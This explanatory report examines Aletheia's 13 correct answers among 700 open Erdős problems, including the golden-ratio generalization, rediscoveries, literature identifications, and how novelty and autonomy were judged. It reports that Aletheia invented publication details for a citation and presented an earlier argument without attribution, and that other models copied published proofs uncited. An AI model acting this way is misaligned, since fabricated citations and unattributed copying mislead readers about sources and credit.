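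For 1/(aₙ²aₙ₊₁), their formulas give an upper value of 2, which does not improve on Erdős's 1975 theorem, and a lower value of √2. Part of this gap arises because Barreto and colleagues use a larger common denominator than necessary. They use (a₁⋯aₙ)², but the terms up to 1/(aₙ₋₁²aₙ) need only one factor of aₙ. With the smaller denominator, the comparison for aₙ = exp(cⁿ) requires only c > √3 ≈ 1.732. The weighted theorem is therefore not sharp for such regular sequences.

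### Who contributed what

Barreto and colleagues open their paper with a declaration of AI use that divides the work into six steps.

| Step | Contribution | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posed the question in 1980 and suggested that a generalization should exist | Erdős and Graham |
| 2 | Solved the original question | Aletheia |
| 3 | Lowered the base from 2 to φ and extended the result to d consecutive numbers | The human authors |
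| 4 | Formulated a weighted version and proved it under stronger conditions | Gemini Deep Think, joined by Aletheia for the proof |
| 5 | Found rational sums showing that the growth condition in step 3 is the best possible | The human authors |
| 6 | Weakened the conditions of the weighted theorem and found more general rational examples | The human authors |

People found both halves of the golden-ratio theorem. The AI's main contributions were the original solution and the idea of the weighted version, which came after the authors had shown the model their own generalization. According to the interaction record in Feng and colleagues' companion paper about Aletheia, the authors asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization".

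The accounts of step 4 disagree. The timeline credits Deep Think and Aletheia with a proof, and Feng and colleagues write in their paper on the Erdős problems that the two systems made major contributions to the formulation and the proof. But the interaction record describes Deep Think's output as "non-rigorous heuristics" and credits the human authors with the rigorous proof. The accounts may differ because the record refers to the final theorem, whose weaker conditions came only in step 6. In any case, the AI systems did not prove the published theorem by themselves.

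Feng and colleagues class the follow-up paper as a collaboration in which people and AI both made essential contributions, and the timeline supports this. But in the introduction to the companion paper, they write that their model "drove" the generalization. Google DeepMind's (2026) phrase in its announcement of 11 February, "helped lead to a generalization", is more accurate because the authors had already generalized the result before Deep Think suggested anything.

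Barreto and colleagues write that Aletheia's original output made clear that some generalization was possible, because it used rough estimates such as 1.7 < 2 and log x < x. A proof that works because 1.7 is less than 2 would presumably also work with a base somewhat below 2. Neither estimate appears in the published solution, so they probably come from the December output whose rigour the five graders had debated. If so, an output that one grader marked as incorrect was still useful to mathematicians who could see where its estimates were looser than necessary.

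The theorem also helps explain why Aletheia could solve Erdős-1051. Erdős and Graham had asked about base 2, which is well above the true threshold, so a proof could use crude estimates. To find the threshold, someone had to ask a different question, and Aletheia's task was only to answer the one in the database.

Aletheia's cycle of checking and revising may not have mattered much for the AI contribution to the follow-up. Feng and colleagues later tried to repeat that contribution with Deep Think alone. They found the exchange too messy to reproduce exactly, but they report that Deep Think "essentially succeeded".

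### Publication and later use

Barreto and colleagues wrote the text of the paper themselves. Feng and colleagues do the same in their own papers because they hold that authors are accountable for a paper's contents and only people can bear that responsibility.

Feng and colleagues rated the follow-up paper level 2 ("publication grade") on their scale of significance, one level above Aletheia's original solution. They warn that this level is deliberately wide and includes most papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential. They listed the paper as submitted for publication, but no journal version seems to have appeared yet.

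The database's description of Erdős-1051, as reproduced by Google DeepMind, now states the golden-ratio theorem and says that it "essentially" gives a complete answer. Nobody appears to have used the theorem to prove other results yet. The LeanMarathon team used the paper to test automated formalization. *From Solvers to Research*, a July 2026 survey of AI in formal mathematics, cites the paper as an example of how research projects report the division of work between people and AI.

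## The other nine results

Aletheia's other nine correct answers are the four independent rediscoveries and the five literature identifications. Feng and colleagues don't claim that any of them are new, although the earlier solution to one, Erdős-659, was not quite complete.

### Erdős-397: products of central binomial coefficients

The central binomial coefficient C(m) is the number of ways to choose m objects out of 2m. The first few are C(1) = 2, C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. Erdős and Graham asked in their 1980 problem book whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of some of these numbers to equal a product of others, if no m occurs twice.

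Aletheia found infinitely many ways. For every whole number k of at least 3,

C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1).

When k = 3, the left side uses 3, 4 and 50, and the right side uses 2, 6 and 49. Since C(m) is (4 − 2/m) times C(m − 1), C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). Dividing both sides by C(49) leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right.

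The ratio formula also explains the third number in each set. Applying it three times shows that C(k − 1) · C(2k) is exactly 4 − 1/(2k − 1)² times C(k) · C(2k − 2). To balance the two products, 4 − 2/m must equal this factor, so m = 2(2k − 1)² = 8k² − 8k + 2. The identity also holds for k = 2, but the left side then uses the number 2 twice, which the problem forbids.

After Aletheia's run, GPT-5.2 Pro produced the same counterexample together with Aristotle, the startup Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, which reproduces the database's description, credits the answer to Somani, who used ChatGPT. Its identity is Aletheia's with a + 1 in place of k. Feng and colleagues could prove from internal logs that Aletheia was first, but they write that they are "content to cede priority".

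Feng and colleagues learned that the problem was essentially identical to the third problem on the first day of a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so there was little claim to priority to give up. In an online discussion of that test, one poster called the problem "too easy". Feng and colleagues conclude that resolving an open Erdős problem can be "completely elementary". The mathematician Noam Elkies had also given a different construction when someone asked the same question on the website MathOverflow. It is unclear whether his argument produces infinitely many solutions, although Bloom believes it can.

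### Erdős-659: few distances overall, but at least three among any four points

A square grid of n points has unusually few distinct distances. Erdős showed in 1946 that the number is at most a constant times n/√log n. But the grid contains many small squares, and the four corners of a square determine only two distinct distances. In 1997 Erdős asked whether n points can have as few distinct distances as the grid, up to a constant factor, if every four of them must determine at least three.

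Aletheia proved that they can. It used the lattice of all points m·(1, 0) + k·(1/2, √7/2), where m and k are whole numbers, and took the n points nearest the origin. The squared distance between any two lattice points is a whole number of the form m² + mk + 2k², and among the chosen points it is at most a constant times n. From 1 to 20, only 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 16 and 18 have this form. Paul Bernays proved in 1912 that the share of such numbers up to X falls like 1/√log X, which gives the required bound of a constant times n/√log n.

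Aletheia then had to check every set of four points. Four points with exactly two distances between them can form only six shapes, apart from differences in size and position. One is the square, and four others contain an equilateral triangle. The last is a trapezoid formed by four corners of a regular pentagon. It has only two distances because any two corners of the pentagon are either a side or a diagonal apart.

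Aletheia ruled out squares and equilateral triangles by treating the points as complex numbers, but comparing areas is simpler. The area of any triangle with corners in this lattice is a whole multiple of √7/4. An equilateral triangle whose squared side is N has area N√3/4, which can't be such a multiple because √3/√7 is irrational. A square whose squared side is N has area N, which is a whole number, but a square in the lattice would consist of two lattice triangles, so its area would be a whole multiple of √7/2. The trapezoid is impossible because the squares of its two distances have the ratio (3 + √5)/2, which is irrational, while squared distances in the lattice are whole numbers.

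Most of this solution already existed for a different lattice. According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 659*, Pieter Moree and Robert Osburn proved in 2006 that an ordinary grid stretched by a factor of √2 in one direction has at most a constant times n/√log n distinct distances. Ben Lund and Adam Sheffer found this construction independently and noted that it contains no squares or equilateral triangles. Sheffer described it in a 2014 blog post, and *On Cartesian Products which Determine Few Distinct Distances* (2016) repeats the observation for a family of stretched grids.

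Lund and Sheffer's argument covers every shape except the trapezoid. One more sentence would exclude it, because the squared distances in their grid are also whole numbers. But the shape is easy to overlook. The mathematician Peter Winkler has set finding all the shapes as a puzzle, warning that "Nearly everyone misses at least one" (quoted in Solipsys' *Four points*, 2017).

While Feng and colleagues were preparing their paper, Benjamin Grayzel of Dartmouth College completed the argument for the grid stretched by √2. *Solution to a Problem of Erdős Concerning Distances and Points* (Grayzel, 2026) credits Gemini 3.0 with the core idea, including the observation about the trapezoid. Boris Alexeev then used Aristotle to formalize the proof in Lean.

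Grayzel spent much of the winter holiday trying to verify Gemini's solution before submitting it to the database's forum on 13 January. The mathematician Terence Tao replied twice within hours and also pointed out the earlier work. Grayzel later wrote on Substack that the gap Gemini had closed "was much smaller than I initially realized". Grayzel still considers the note the first complete solution, but writes that it doesn't really matter as a standalone result.

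Feng and colleagues' label for Erdős-659, "independent rediscovery", slightly understates Aletheia's result. Aletheia's solution came before Grayzel's and was complete, unlike the 2014 argument. It also used a different lattice from Lund and Sheffer's, which is weak evidence that Aletheia did not simply copy them, and the team found no visit to Sheffer's post in its reasoning logs. But a claim of novelty would have depended on one missing case with a one-sentence proof, so the team was right not to claim it.

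### Erdős-1089: distances in high dimensions

Erdős-1089 is also about how many points can have only a few distinct distances between them, but in high-dimensional space. Let g(d, n) be the smallest number such that any g(d, n) points in d-dimensional space determine at least n distinct distances. In 1975 Erdős asked for estimates of g(d, n), and in particular whether g(d, n)/dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as d increases with n fixed.

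Aletheia proved that the limit is 1/(n − 1)! for every n ≥ 2. For n = 3, the limit is 1/2, so the largest sets with only two distances have about d²/2 points when d is large. The case n = 1 is trivial because two points always determine one distance and a single point determines none.

The proof bounds g(d, n) above and below by binomial coefficients. Let s = n − 1, and consider sets with at most s distances. For the lower bound, Aletheia used all lists of zeros and ones that have length d + 1 and contain exactly s ones. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in (d + 1)-dimensional space. Because the coordinates of each point add up to s, the points all lie in a flat d-dimensional part of that space. If two different lists have k ones in the same places, they differ in 2(s − k) places, so the distance between them is √(2(s − k)). Since k is between 0 and s − 1, at most s different distances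 occur.

The number of such lists is the number of ways to choose s places out of d + 1. For the upper bound, Aletheia cited a 1983 theorem of Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton, which states that a set with at most s distances has no more points than there are ways to choose s objects out of d + s.

With s = 2 and d = 10, the two bounds are 55 and 66 points. With d = 1,000, they are 500,500 and 501,501, both very close to d²/2. For any fixed s, both bounds behave like dˢ/s! as d grows, which gives the limit.

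The team's experts eventually found the same answer in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Scientific American reported that Gemini found the remark, but Feng and colleagues say that people found it and that Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper while working on the problem.

However, Aletheia's reasoning mentions the 1983 paper many times. That paper is the sequel to the 1981 one, with almost the same title and two of the same authors. Feng and colleagues therefore consider Erdős-1089 a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism" from the training data.

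Their suspicion is reasonable, but the proof doesn't help confirm it. Anyone who knows the 1983 theorem needs only a lower bound of matching size, and lists of zeros and ones with a fixed number of ones are a standard source of examples, so Aletheia could have reached the result without seeing the 1981 remark. Either way, the difficult part of the solution is the upper bound, which Aletheia took from the literature and credited correctly.

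### Erdős-935: repeated prime factors in consecutive numbers

The powerful part of a whole number is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once. For example, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5 is 2³ · 3² = 72. A number is powerful if it equals its powerful part. Erdős-935 contains three questions about the powerful part of a product of consecutive numbers, n(n + 1)⋯(n + ℓ).

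1. Is the powerful part always below n^(2+ε) for large n, however small the fixed number ε > 0?
2. If the product has at least three factors, can its powerful part exceed n² by an arbitrarily large factor?
3. If the product has at least three factors, does the ratio of its powerful part to n^(ℓ+1) tend to zero?

Aletheia answered the second question, and the answer is yes. Two consecutive numbers can both be powerful, such as 8 and 9. Erdős (1975), in *Problems and results on number theoretic properties of consecutive integers*, recalls asking Kurt Mahler almost forty years earlier whether this happens infinitely often. Mahler immediately answered that it does, because the Pell equation x² − 8y² = 1 has infinitely many whole-number solutions. For each solution, n = 8y² and n + 1 = x² are both powerful.

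The first four solutions give these numbers:

| x | y | n = 8y² | n + 1 = x² | n + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 = 2 · 5 |
| 17 | 6 | 288 | 289 | 290 = 2 · 5 · 29 |
| 99 | 35 | 9,800 | 9,801 | 9,802 = 2 · 13² · 29 |
| 577 | 204 | 332,928 | 332,929 | 332,930 = 2 · 5 · 13² · 197 |

The powerful part of n(n + 1) is the whole product, which is slightly more than n². Including n + 2 in the product multiplies the powerful part by at least the powerful part of n + 2. In the third row of the table, n + 2 is divisible by 13², so the powerful part of 9,800 · 9,801 · 9,802 is more than 169n². Finding solutions for which n + 2 = x² + 1 is divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime is enough to answer Erdős's question.

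Aletheia did this for every prime p that leaves the remainder 5 when divided by 8. There are infinitely many such primes. All solutions of the Pell equation come from powers of α = 3 + √8, since the k-th solution satisfies x + y√8 = αᵏ. The reciprocal of α is 3 − √8, so 2x = αᵏ + α⁻ᵏ. Squaring gives

4x² = α²ᵏ + α⁻²ᵏ + 2.

Suppose α²ᵏ ≡ −α (mod p²). Then the right side is congruent to −α − 1/α + 2 modulo p², which equals −4 because α + 1/α = 6. Therefore p² divides 4x² + 4, and since p is odd, p² divides x² + 1.

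It remains to find a suitable k. Because 2 is not a square modulo p, raising 1 + √2 to the power p gives 1 − √2 modulo p. Multiplying this by 1 + √2 gives −1. Since α is the square of 1 + √2, it follows that α to the power (p + 1)/2 is −1 modulo p. Raising this to the power p gives −1 modulo p². The exponent is now p(p + 1)/2, which is odd, so multiplying by one more α gives an even exponent, 2k, and the value −α modulo p², as required.

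Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and "at the level of a graduate student exercise". In his 1975 paper, Erdős already gave Mahler's Pell equation and said the answer to the second question is probably yes. He found the first question much harder, writing that a positive answer "seems very difficult to prove", and he couldn't prove the third statement. According to Feng and colleagues, the third would follow from the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of a, b and a + b.

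Feng and colleagues counted Erdős-935 as novel in the first version of their paper but not in the revision. A reader, Wouter van Doorn, recognised the argument and noticed that the question is almost identical to part of another entry in the database, Erdős-367. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, twelve days before Aletheia's run began.

Van Doorn works for a customer service company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics about a decade ago. He is the fourth-most-prolific commenter on Bloom's website, according to Quanta Magazine.

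Erdős-367 concerns the product of the powerful parts of consecutive numbers, while Erdős-935 concerns the powerful part of their product. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, so any example that makes the first large also works for Erdős-935. Prime Reboot's *Problem #367*, a copy of the database entry, reports van Doorn's result that for three consecutive numbers the product in Erdős-367 is at least a constant times n² log n infinitely often.

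Aletheia's proof gives the same rate, although Erdős's question doesn't ask for one. The index k in the proof is about p²/4, and log n is about 3.5k. So p² is slightly larger than log n, and the powerful part is at least about n² log n.

An AI system had also contributed to van Doorn's version. dwohnitmok's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* summarizes a post in which Tao describes giving a key identity from van Doorn's argument to Gemini Deep Think, which proved the identity in about ten minutes. Tao then spent half an hour making the proof more elementary, and Alexeev used Aristotle to help formalize the argument in Lean.

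Feng and colleagues confirmed from the logs that Aletheia had not opened the page for Erdős-367, and van Doorn's comment was too recent to be in the base model's training data. On 5 February 2026 they reclassified the result as an independent rediscovery. The earlier solution was in a comment on the website that supplied the 700 problems, but it was posted under Erdős-367, so a search for papers about Erdős-935 would not have found it.

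### Erdős-333 and the Christmas announcement

The best-known of the five literature identifications is Erdős-333, because people briefly believed an AI system had been the first to solve it. Kevin Barreto, later a co-author of the Aletheia paper, and Liam Price had become friends on a chat server about AI. In December 2025 they began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

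Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Erdős-333 on Bloom's website. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was "the first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that people hadn't already solved. The claim attracted attention on social media.

A few hours later, another user, from the Aletheia team, replied that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper with Donald Newman. The team knew about the paper because Aletheia had cited it in its run earlier that month. Barreto acknowledged the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully for problems marked as open. It was the second time this had happened to him, and he called the experience "quite gut-wrenching".

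A set of whole numbers has density zero if its share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every such set A, there is a set B with far fewer than √N members up to N such that every number in A is a sum of two members of B. To produce all the numbers up to N, B would need at least about √N members, because b numbers have only about b²/2 pairwise sums. Producing only the numbers in a sparse set A might take far fewer.

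It often doesn't. Erdős and Newman proved that, for almost all sets of m numbers up to N, the set B needs at least m/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. This is because each small set B can produce only a limited number of different sets A, and there aren't enough small sets B to produce most of them. If m is about N^0.6 and N is large, the smaller bound is √N/2, even though the m numbers are a vanishing share of the numbers up to N. Combining such sets at larger and larger values of N gives an infinite set A of density zero for which the answer is no.

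Feng and colleagues find it "somewhat puzzling" that Erdős posed the question in 1980, three years after publishing a theorem that answers it. The 1977 paper does not state the result for infinite sets and mentions the step of combining finite sets only as a familiar process. Perhaps Erdős forgot the theorem or did not connect it to the question.

Aletheia's output repeated the 1977 paper's argument at length without attributing it to Erdős and Newman, then listed the paper as a reference in its last line. A reader could have mistaken the argument for Aletheia's own. Still, the reference was accurate, and the team used it to correct a false claim within hours.

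### The remaining literature identifications

Erdős-705 concerns points in the plane, with a line joining any two points at distance exactly 1. Erdős asked whether three colours are enough to give joined points different colours if the network has no short loops. He had proved in 1959 that networks in general may need many colours even without short loops, but it seemed possible that the geometry of the plane would prevent this.

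It doesn't, as Paul O'Donnell showed in a 1999 thesis and two papers published in 2000. For any chosen length, he constructed networks of this kind that need four colours and have no loops shorter than that length. Aletheia cited this work correctly. Feng and colleagues removed obvious steps from its answer, including a sentence explaining that 4 is not at most 3.

Aletheia's solution to Erdős-992 was also correct and long-winded. The problem involves an increasing sequence of whole numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, … and a number α between 0 and 1. The products αx₁, αx₂, …, αx_N each have a fractional part, the part after the decimal point. The discrepancy measures how unevenly these N fractional parts are spread. It is the largest difference, over all intervals between 0 and 1, between the number of them in the interval and the number expected from its length.

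For random points, the discrepancy is usually about √N, and only occasionally slightly larger. Erdős asked whether something similar is true here for almost every α. One version of the question allows an extra factor of log N raised to a power that tends to zero, and the other allows only a power of log log N. István Berkes and Walter Philipp showed in 1994 that the answer to both versions is no. They constructed a sequence for which, for almost every α, the discrepancy is repeatedly as large as a constant times √(N log N). The extra factor, log N to the power 1/2, is too large for either version.

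Erdős-591 is a question about infinite orders. The ordinal ω describes the order of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and ω² describes infinitely many copies of that sequence placed one after another. The ordinal in the problem, ω^(ω²), is much longer but still countable. The problem concerns a set of points arranged in this order, with every pair joined by a red or a blue line. If no three points have only blue lines between them, must some subset with the same order type as the whole set have only red lines between its points?

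Carl Darby and Rene Schipperus independently proved that there must be. Darby's proof remained unpublished, and Schipperus published a more general theorem in 2010. Jean Larson strengthened the result by allowing blue triangles and forbidding only sets of four points whose connecting lines are all blue. Aletheia cited Schipperus's theorem, which covers certain ordinals of the form ω^(ω^β), including those where β is the sum of two ordinals of a particular type. It then checked that β = 2 qualifies, because 2 = 1 + 1 and 1 is of this type.

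Aletheia's output also included the claim that the result fails if one forbids only blue sets of five points. This claim is correct and appears in the literature, but Aletheia's argument for it was invalid, so Feng and colleagues omitted it. As with Erdős-654 and Erdős-1040, the Verifier failed to detect a faulty argument that accompanied a correct answer.

The remaining problem, Erdős-1105, comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Miklós Simonovits and Vera Sós. Every pair of n points is joined by a coloured line. The question is how many different colours the lines can have without creating a "rainbow" copy of a given shape, one in which every line has a different colour.

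For triangles, one can use n − 1 colours. Number the points from 1 to n and give each line a colour determined by its lower-numbered end. In any triangle, the two lines that meet at the lowest-numbered point then have the same colour. Erdős and his co-authors conjectured that, for loops through k points, the maximum number of colours is

((k − 2)/2 + 1/(k − 1)) · n,

up to an error that stays bounded as n grows. This gives about n for triangles and about 4n/3 for loops of four points. They also proposed an exact formula for paths.

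Juan José Montellano-Ballesteros and Victor Neumann-Lara proved the conjecture for loops in 2005, and Long-Tu Yuan proved the formula for paths in a 2021 preprint. Bloom's page for the problem already mentioned Yuan's work, so Aletheia contributed only the reference for loops. Feng and colleagues write that Aletheia's response only cited and summarized the two papers.

Even so, Aletheia invented publication details in its citation of Yuan's paper, which was still unpublished when Feng and colleagues wrote theirs. The paper exists and contains the result, so the error doesn't affect the answer. But it would lead readers to believe that a journal had accepted the proof, and they couldn't find the paper using those details.

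## What separates the four from the nine

All 13 results are correct, some after small repairs. The only difference between the four and the other nine is that nobody is known to have solved the four earlier. Feng and colleagues write that the longest and hardest step of the project, harder than checking the proofs, was finding out whether earlier solutions existed and whether Aletheia had answered the question Erdős meant.

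### The tests of novelty

The main test was a search of the literature. Specialists on the team looked for earlier solutions and asked outside experts when they were sure a proof was correct but unsure whether it was new. Failing to find an earlier solution doesn't prove that a result is new. An earlier solution may even be older than the question. Marshall Hall mentioned a counterexample to Erdős-707, which is not among the 13, in passing in 1947. Erdős posed the problem decades later, so a search for papers that cite it can't find Hall's counterexample.

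Outside experts can recognise an argument by its method, even if it appeared under another name. But they know only their own areas, and they can't recall a solution its discoverer thought too unimportant to publish.

The team also scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs to check whether it had opened a known earlier solution during its run. No earlier solution is known for the four results, so there was nothing to look for, and the scans can't support their novelty. The scans only helped sort the other nine into rediscoveries and literature identifications. Outsiders probably can't repeat them, because the team released its prompts and the model's outputs but apparently not the full logs.

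The last test uses the training cutoff, the date after which nothing could have entered the model's training data. If a source appeared after that date, the model can't have learned it in training, but the logs are still needed to rule out that the model found it online. Among the four rediscoveries, this test helps only with Erdős-935, because the sources for the other three were public by 2014. According to Feng and colleagues in the companion paper, a January 2026 version of the model had a cutoff between July 2024 and July 2025. The version in the December run was slightly older, so anything published before mid-2024 could have been in its training data.

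A computer-checked proof would not have helped with any of this. In the Lean discussion that Asher began, Joseph Myers pointed out that formalization could have separated the flawed solutions from the correct ones, but could do less to show whether the correct ones were interesting. Kevin Barreto replied that he had pushed for automatic formalization, but the team decided against it because people would still have had to check that each formal statement matched the problem. *From Solvers to Research* draws the same distinction in general terms: a proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, while a claim of new research also needs a search for earlier work.

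### Subconscious plagiarism

The logs can't rule out subconscious plagiarism. During training, the model might have read an earlier solution or another text that repeats its idea, and the logs of a later run might not show this.

Erdős-1089 is the most likely case among the 13. Erdős-75, which the team eventually excluded, shows how hard it can be to settle such a suspicion. The problem is about colouring the points of infinite networks so that joined points have different colours. Erdős asked for a network that needs uncountably many colours, even though every large finite piece contains a very large group of points with no two joined. In a stronger version, this group must make up at least a fixed fraction of the piece.

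A different Google DeepMind model answered the stronger version as the database then stated it. The points of its network are pairs (x, y), with x before y in a huge ordered set, and each pair (x, y) is joined to every pair (y, z). Any n of these pairs include at least n/4 with no two joined. Suppose each element of the ordered set is put into one of two boxes at random, and a pair is kept only if its first element is in box one and its second is in box two. Two joined pairs can't both be kept, because the element they share would have to be in both boxes. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some way of filling the boxes keeps at least n/4 of them.

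The team later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper that Erdős had co-written. They struggled to tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered it or copied it. This stopped mattering when outside experts noticed that the problem statement was flawed. Erdős had meant to limit the size of the whole network too, but left this condition out of the paper from which the database took the problem.

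*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes more blatant copying in the second batch of First Proof, which tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished research problems. In several cases, models solved a problem by translating a published proof line by line, including its terminology and notation, without citing it, which a human reviewer would have called plagiarism.

Copying of that kind is easy to recognise once someone has found the original. But the argument in Aletheia's solution to Erdős-654 is so short that two people who found it independently would write nearly the same thing. If an earlier version turns up, the wording probably won't show whether Aletheia had seen it.

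### From nine to five to four

At one point, the team counted nine novel results. After they searched the literature and showed the solutions privately to outside experts, five remained when the paper first appeared. Erdős-935 was later reclassified, leaving four.

Feng and colleagues write that whenever they lowered the count of novel results, the reason was earlier work found in the literature, never a mathematical error. This is weaker evidence that Aletheia's proofs are reliable than it might seem, because mathematicians had already discarded the wrong solutions before they investigated novelty. It does show that the team judged correctness better than novelty, since five of the nine results they had at some point considered novel turned out not to be.

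Feng and colleagues say that, in their experience, it is very unusual for mathematicians to publish something that is already known. They suggest that AI solutions to Erdős problems so often turn out to be known because they are so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them. The known earlier sources fit this explanation. They include a remark in a paper on another question, a blog post, a comment on a website and a problem from an Olympiad selection test.

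The team did not distinguish new solutions from old ones entirely consistently. In a table of results by all AI systems, they count another system's solution to Erdős-281 as an autonomous resolution, even though people later found an earlier solution in the literature. They note that the two solutions differ. But Aletheia's solution to Erdős-659 also differs from the earlier work, since it uses another lattice, and they class it as a rediscovery.

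### Novelty and difficulty

Novel solutions are not necessarily harder, as Erdős-935 and Erdős-654 show. The counterexample for Erdős-654 needs only school geometry and a simple fact about powers of 2 and 3. The proof for Erdős-935 uses a Pell equation and calculations modulo the square of a prime, which are much more advanced than anything in Erdős-654 but standard for a graduate student in number theory.

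Erdős-935 nevertheless counts as old and Erdős-654 as new. If van Doorn had never posted his comment, Aletheia's proof of Erdős-935 would be the same but would probably count as novel. Similarly, someone could remove Erdős-654 from the list by finding an old forum post that places points on two axes.

Aletheia's solution to problem 7 in the first batch of First Proof is a more extreme example. It took about ten times as much computation as anything the team had seen before, and it is much more substantial than the solution to Erdős-654. Feng and colleagues would have considered it worth publishing as a new result if three mathematicians had not already solved the problem.

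The test of Gemini Deep Think without Aletheia's checking procedure also suggests that the novel results were not especially hard. Deep Think solved three of the four novel problems and all four rediscoveries, but only one of the five literature identifications. The clearest difference was therefore between problems Aletheia had solved with its own argument and those for which it had found a paper.

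Feng and colleagues keep rediscoveries separate from literature identifications for a similar reason. All credit for a rediscovery belongs to the original authors, but a rediscovery is still better evidence of Aletheia's abilities than finding a reference is. Grouping the four novel results with the four rediscoveries is a better way to judge what the system can do than comparing them with all nine.

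### What "autonomous" covers

In the companion paper, Feng and colleagues propose three levels of autonomy for AI-assisted mathematics.

- **Level H (primarily human).** People produce the core mathematics, and AI makes at most minor contributions, such as literature searches or routine proofs. This includes cases where a conversation with an AI system inspires a mathematician but the system contributes no mathematics of its own.
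- **Level C (collaboration).** People and AI both contribute something essential.
- **Level A (essentially autonomous).** AI produces the core mathematical content without any essential human intervention.

All four results are at level A. The label describes where the argument came from, and people did most of the other work. Bloom had selected and worded the questions. The team chose his collection and graded Aletheia's candidates in two rounds. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields first quickly eliminated wrong solutions, and specialists then examined the rest. The team then discarded wrong parts, corrected errors and citations, and rewrote the solutions. For Erdős-1051, they also chose which of two outputs to publish after the graders disagreed.

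Running Aletheia on all 700 open problems strengthens the claim of autonomy in one respect, because nobody had to pick out the problems that looked suitable for AI. Feng and colleagues write that successes in research mathematics are rare and that a good intuition for what AI can do may be important for finding them, but the team didn't need that intuition in advance for this run.

Discarding the incorrect parts was an important contribution, because a reader without the necessary expertise could not have told which of Aletheia's answers to Erdős-654 and Erdős-1040 were correct.

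Most repairs to the remaining arguments were trivial, but for Erdős-652 someone had to replace the theorem Aletheia cited and redo the calculation at the main step of the proof. Level A still seems right, since Aletheia planned the proof and the repair needed no new idea, but this is the weakest of the four claims to autonomy.

The team used a stricter procedure for First Proof in February 2026. They pasted in the problem statements unchanged, and a prompt fixed in advance made the model check its solution and produce the final document. Nobody edited or reformatted the outputs before experts graded them. The published solutions to the Erdős problems are human rewrites, so they are not autonomous in this stricter sense.

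### The scale of significance

Feng and colleagues grade a result's mathematical significance separately from the AI's autonomy. They based this approach on the standard levels for self-driving cars, after mathematicians they consulted asked for more openness about AI's role and the importance of the results. They admit that AI's proponents have obvious reasons to exaggerate, and that mathematicians do too, because crediting AI brings publicity.

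| Level of significance | Definition | Results placed there, with level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad or as an exercise for doctoral students | Erdős-652, 654 and 1040 (A) |
| 1: Minor novelty | A new result that falls short of a research paper | Erdős-1051 (A) |
| 2: Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable research journal | The golden-ratio paper that grew out of Erdős-1051 (C), a paper on constants in arithmetic geometry (A) and three others (C or H) |
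| 3: Major advance | Published in one of the five leading general journals | None |
| 4: Landmark breakthrough | A result of generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

Three of the four "seemingly novel" results thus have "negligible novelty" on the team's own scale. The labels are compatible because "seemingly novel" means that no earlier solution is known, and "negligible novelty" means that the solution adds almost nothing to existing methods.

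The March 2026 version's table of results no longer includes Erdős-935, but its text still puts the problem at level 0 with autonomy A, next to Erdős-654. The mention is probably left over from before the reclassification. The grade is reasonable, since van Doorn's comment concerns who was first, not the quality of the proof.

### Where the classification stands

Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty and attribute the problems' "open" status to obscurity, but they single out Erdős-1051 as slightly non-trivial. Both views seem about right, since the other three solutions are short applications of standard ideas, whereas Erdős-1051 belongs to an area with its own literature and led to a research paper.

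The classification appears unchanged since February 2026. In November, Liu (2026) still wrote in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that Aletheia "autonomously solved four open Erdős problems". "Four questions" would be more accurate, because Feng and colleagues count two of the results as partial. Adamczewski and Bloom, by comparison, treat problem 12 as open even though two of its three parts are settled.

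Liu lists the four under small research results but calls GPT-5.2 Pro's January 2026 solutions to other Erdős problems low-hanging fruit, probably because the entry for the four also includes Aletheia's research papers. Feng and colleagues describe their own study's findings as "low-hanging fruit."

The absence of further changes is some evidence that the four are new. Van Doorn recognised the argument for Erdős-935 soon after the paper appeared, and Terence Tao runs a public wiki that tracks AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, so someone would probably notice another predecessor. This evidence is limited because people have less reason to search for a solution once a problem counts as solved.

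Erdős-652 has the weakest claim to novelty. Bloom's database credits Aletheia with solving Erdős-1051, in a description that Google DeepMind reproduces, but its entry for Erdős-652 credits only Mathialagan's 2021 theorem. Feng and colleagues knew of this theorem when they wrote their paper, because GPT-5.2 Pro had used it.

Their treatment of Erdős-333 supports Bloom's view. They classify that problem as already solved because the answer follows immediately from Erdős and Newman's theorem. The answer to Erdős-652 follows just as directly from Mathialagan's theorem. The main difference is that Aletheia cited Erdős and Newman but based its proof for Erdős-652 on a theorem other than Mathialagan's. By the same standard, Erdős-652 would be an independent rediscovery, and only three of the results would be novel.

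## How often the search succeeded, beside later AI searches

Aletheia attempted 700 problems and correctly answered the intended question on 13, or 1.9%. The four novel results make up 0.6% of the problems attempted.

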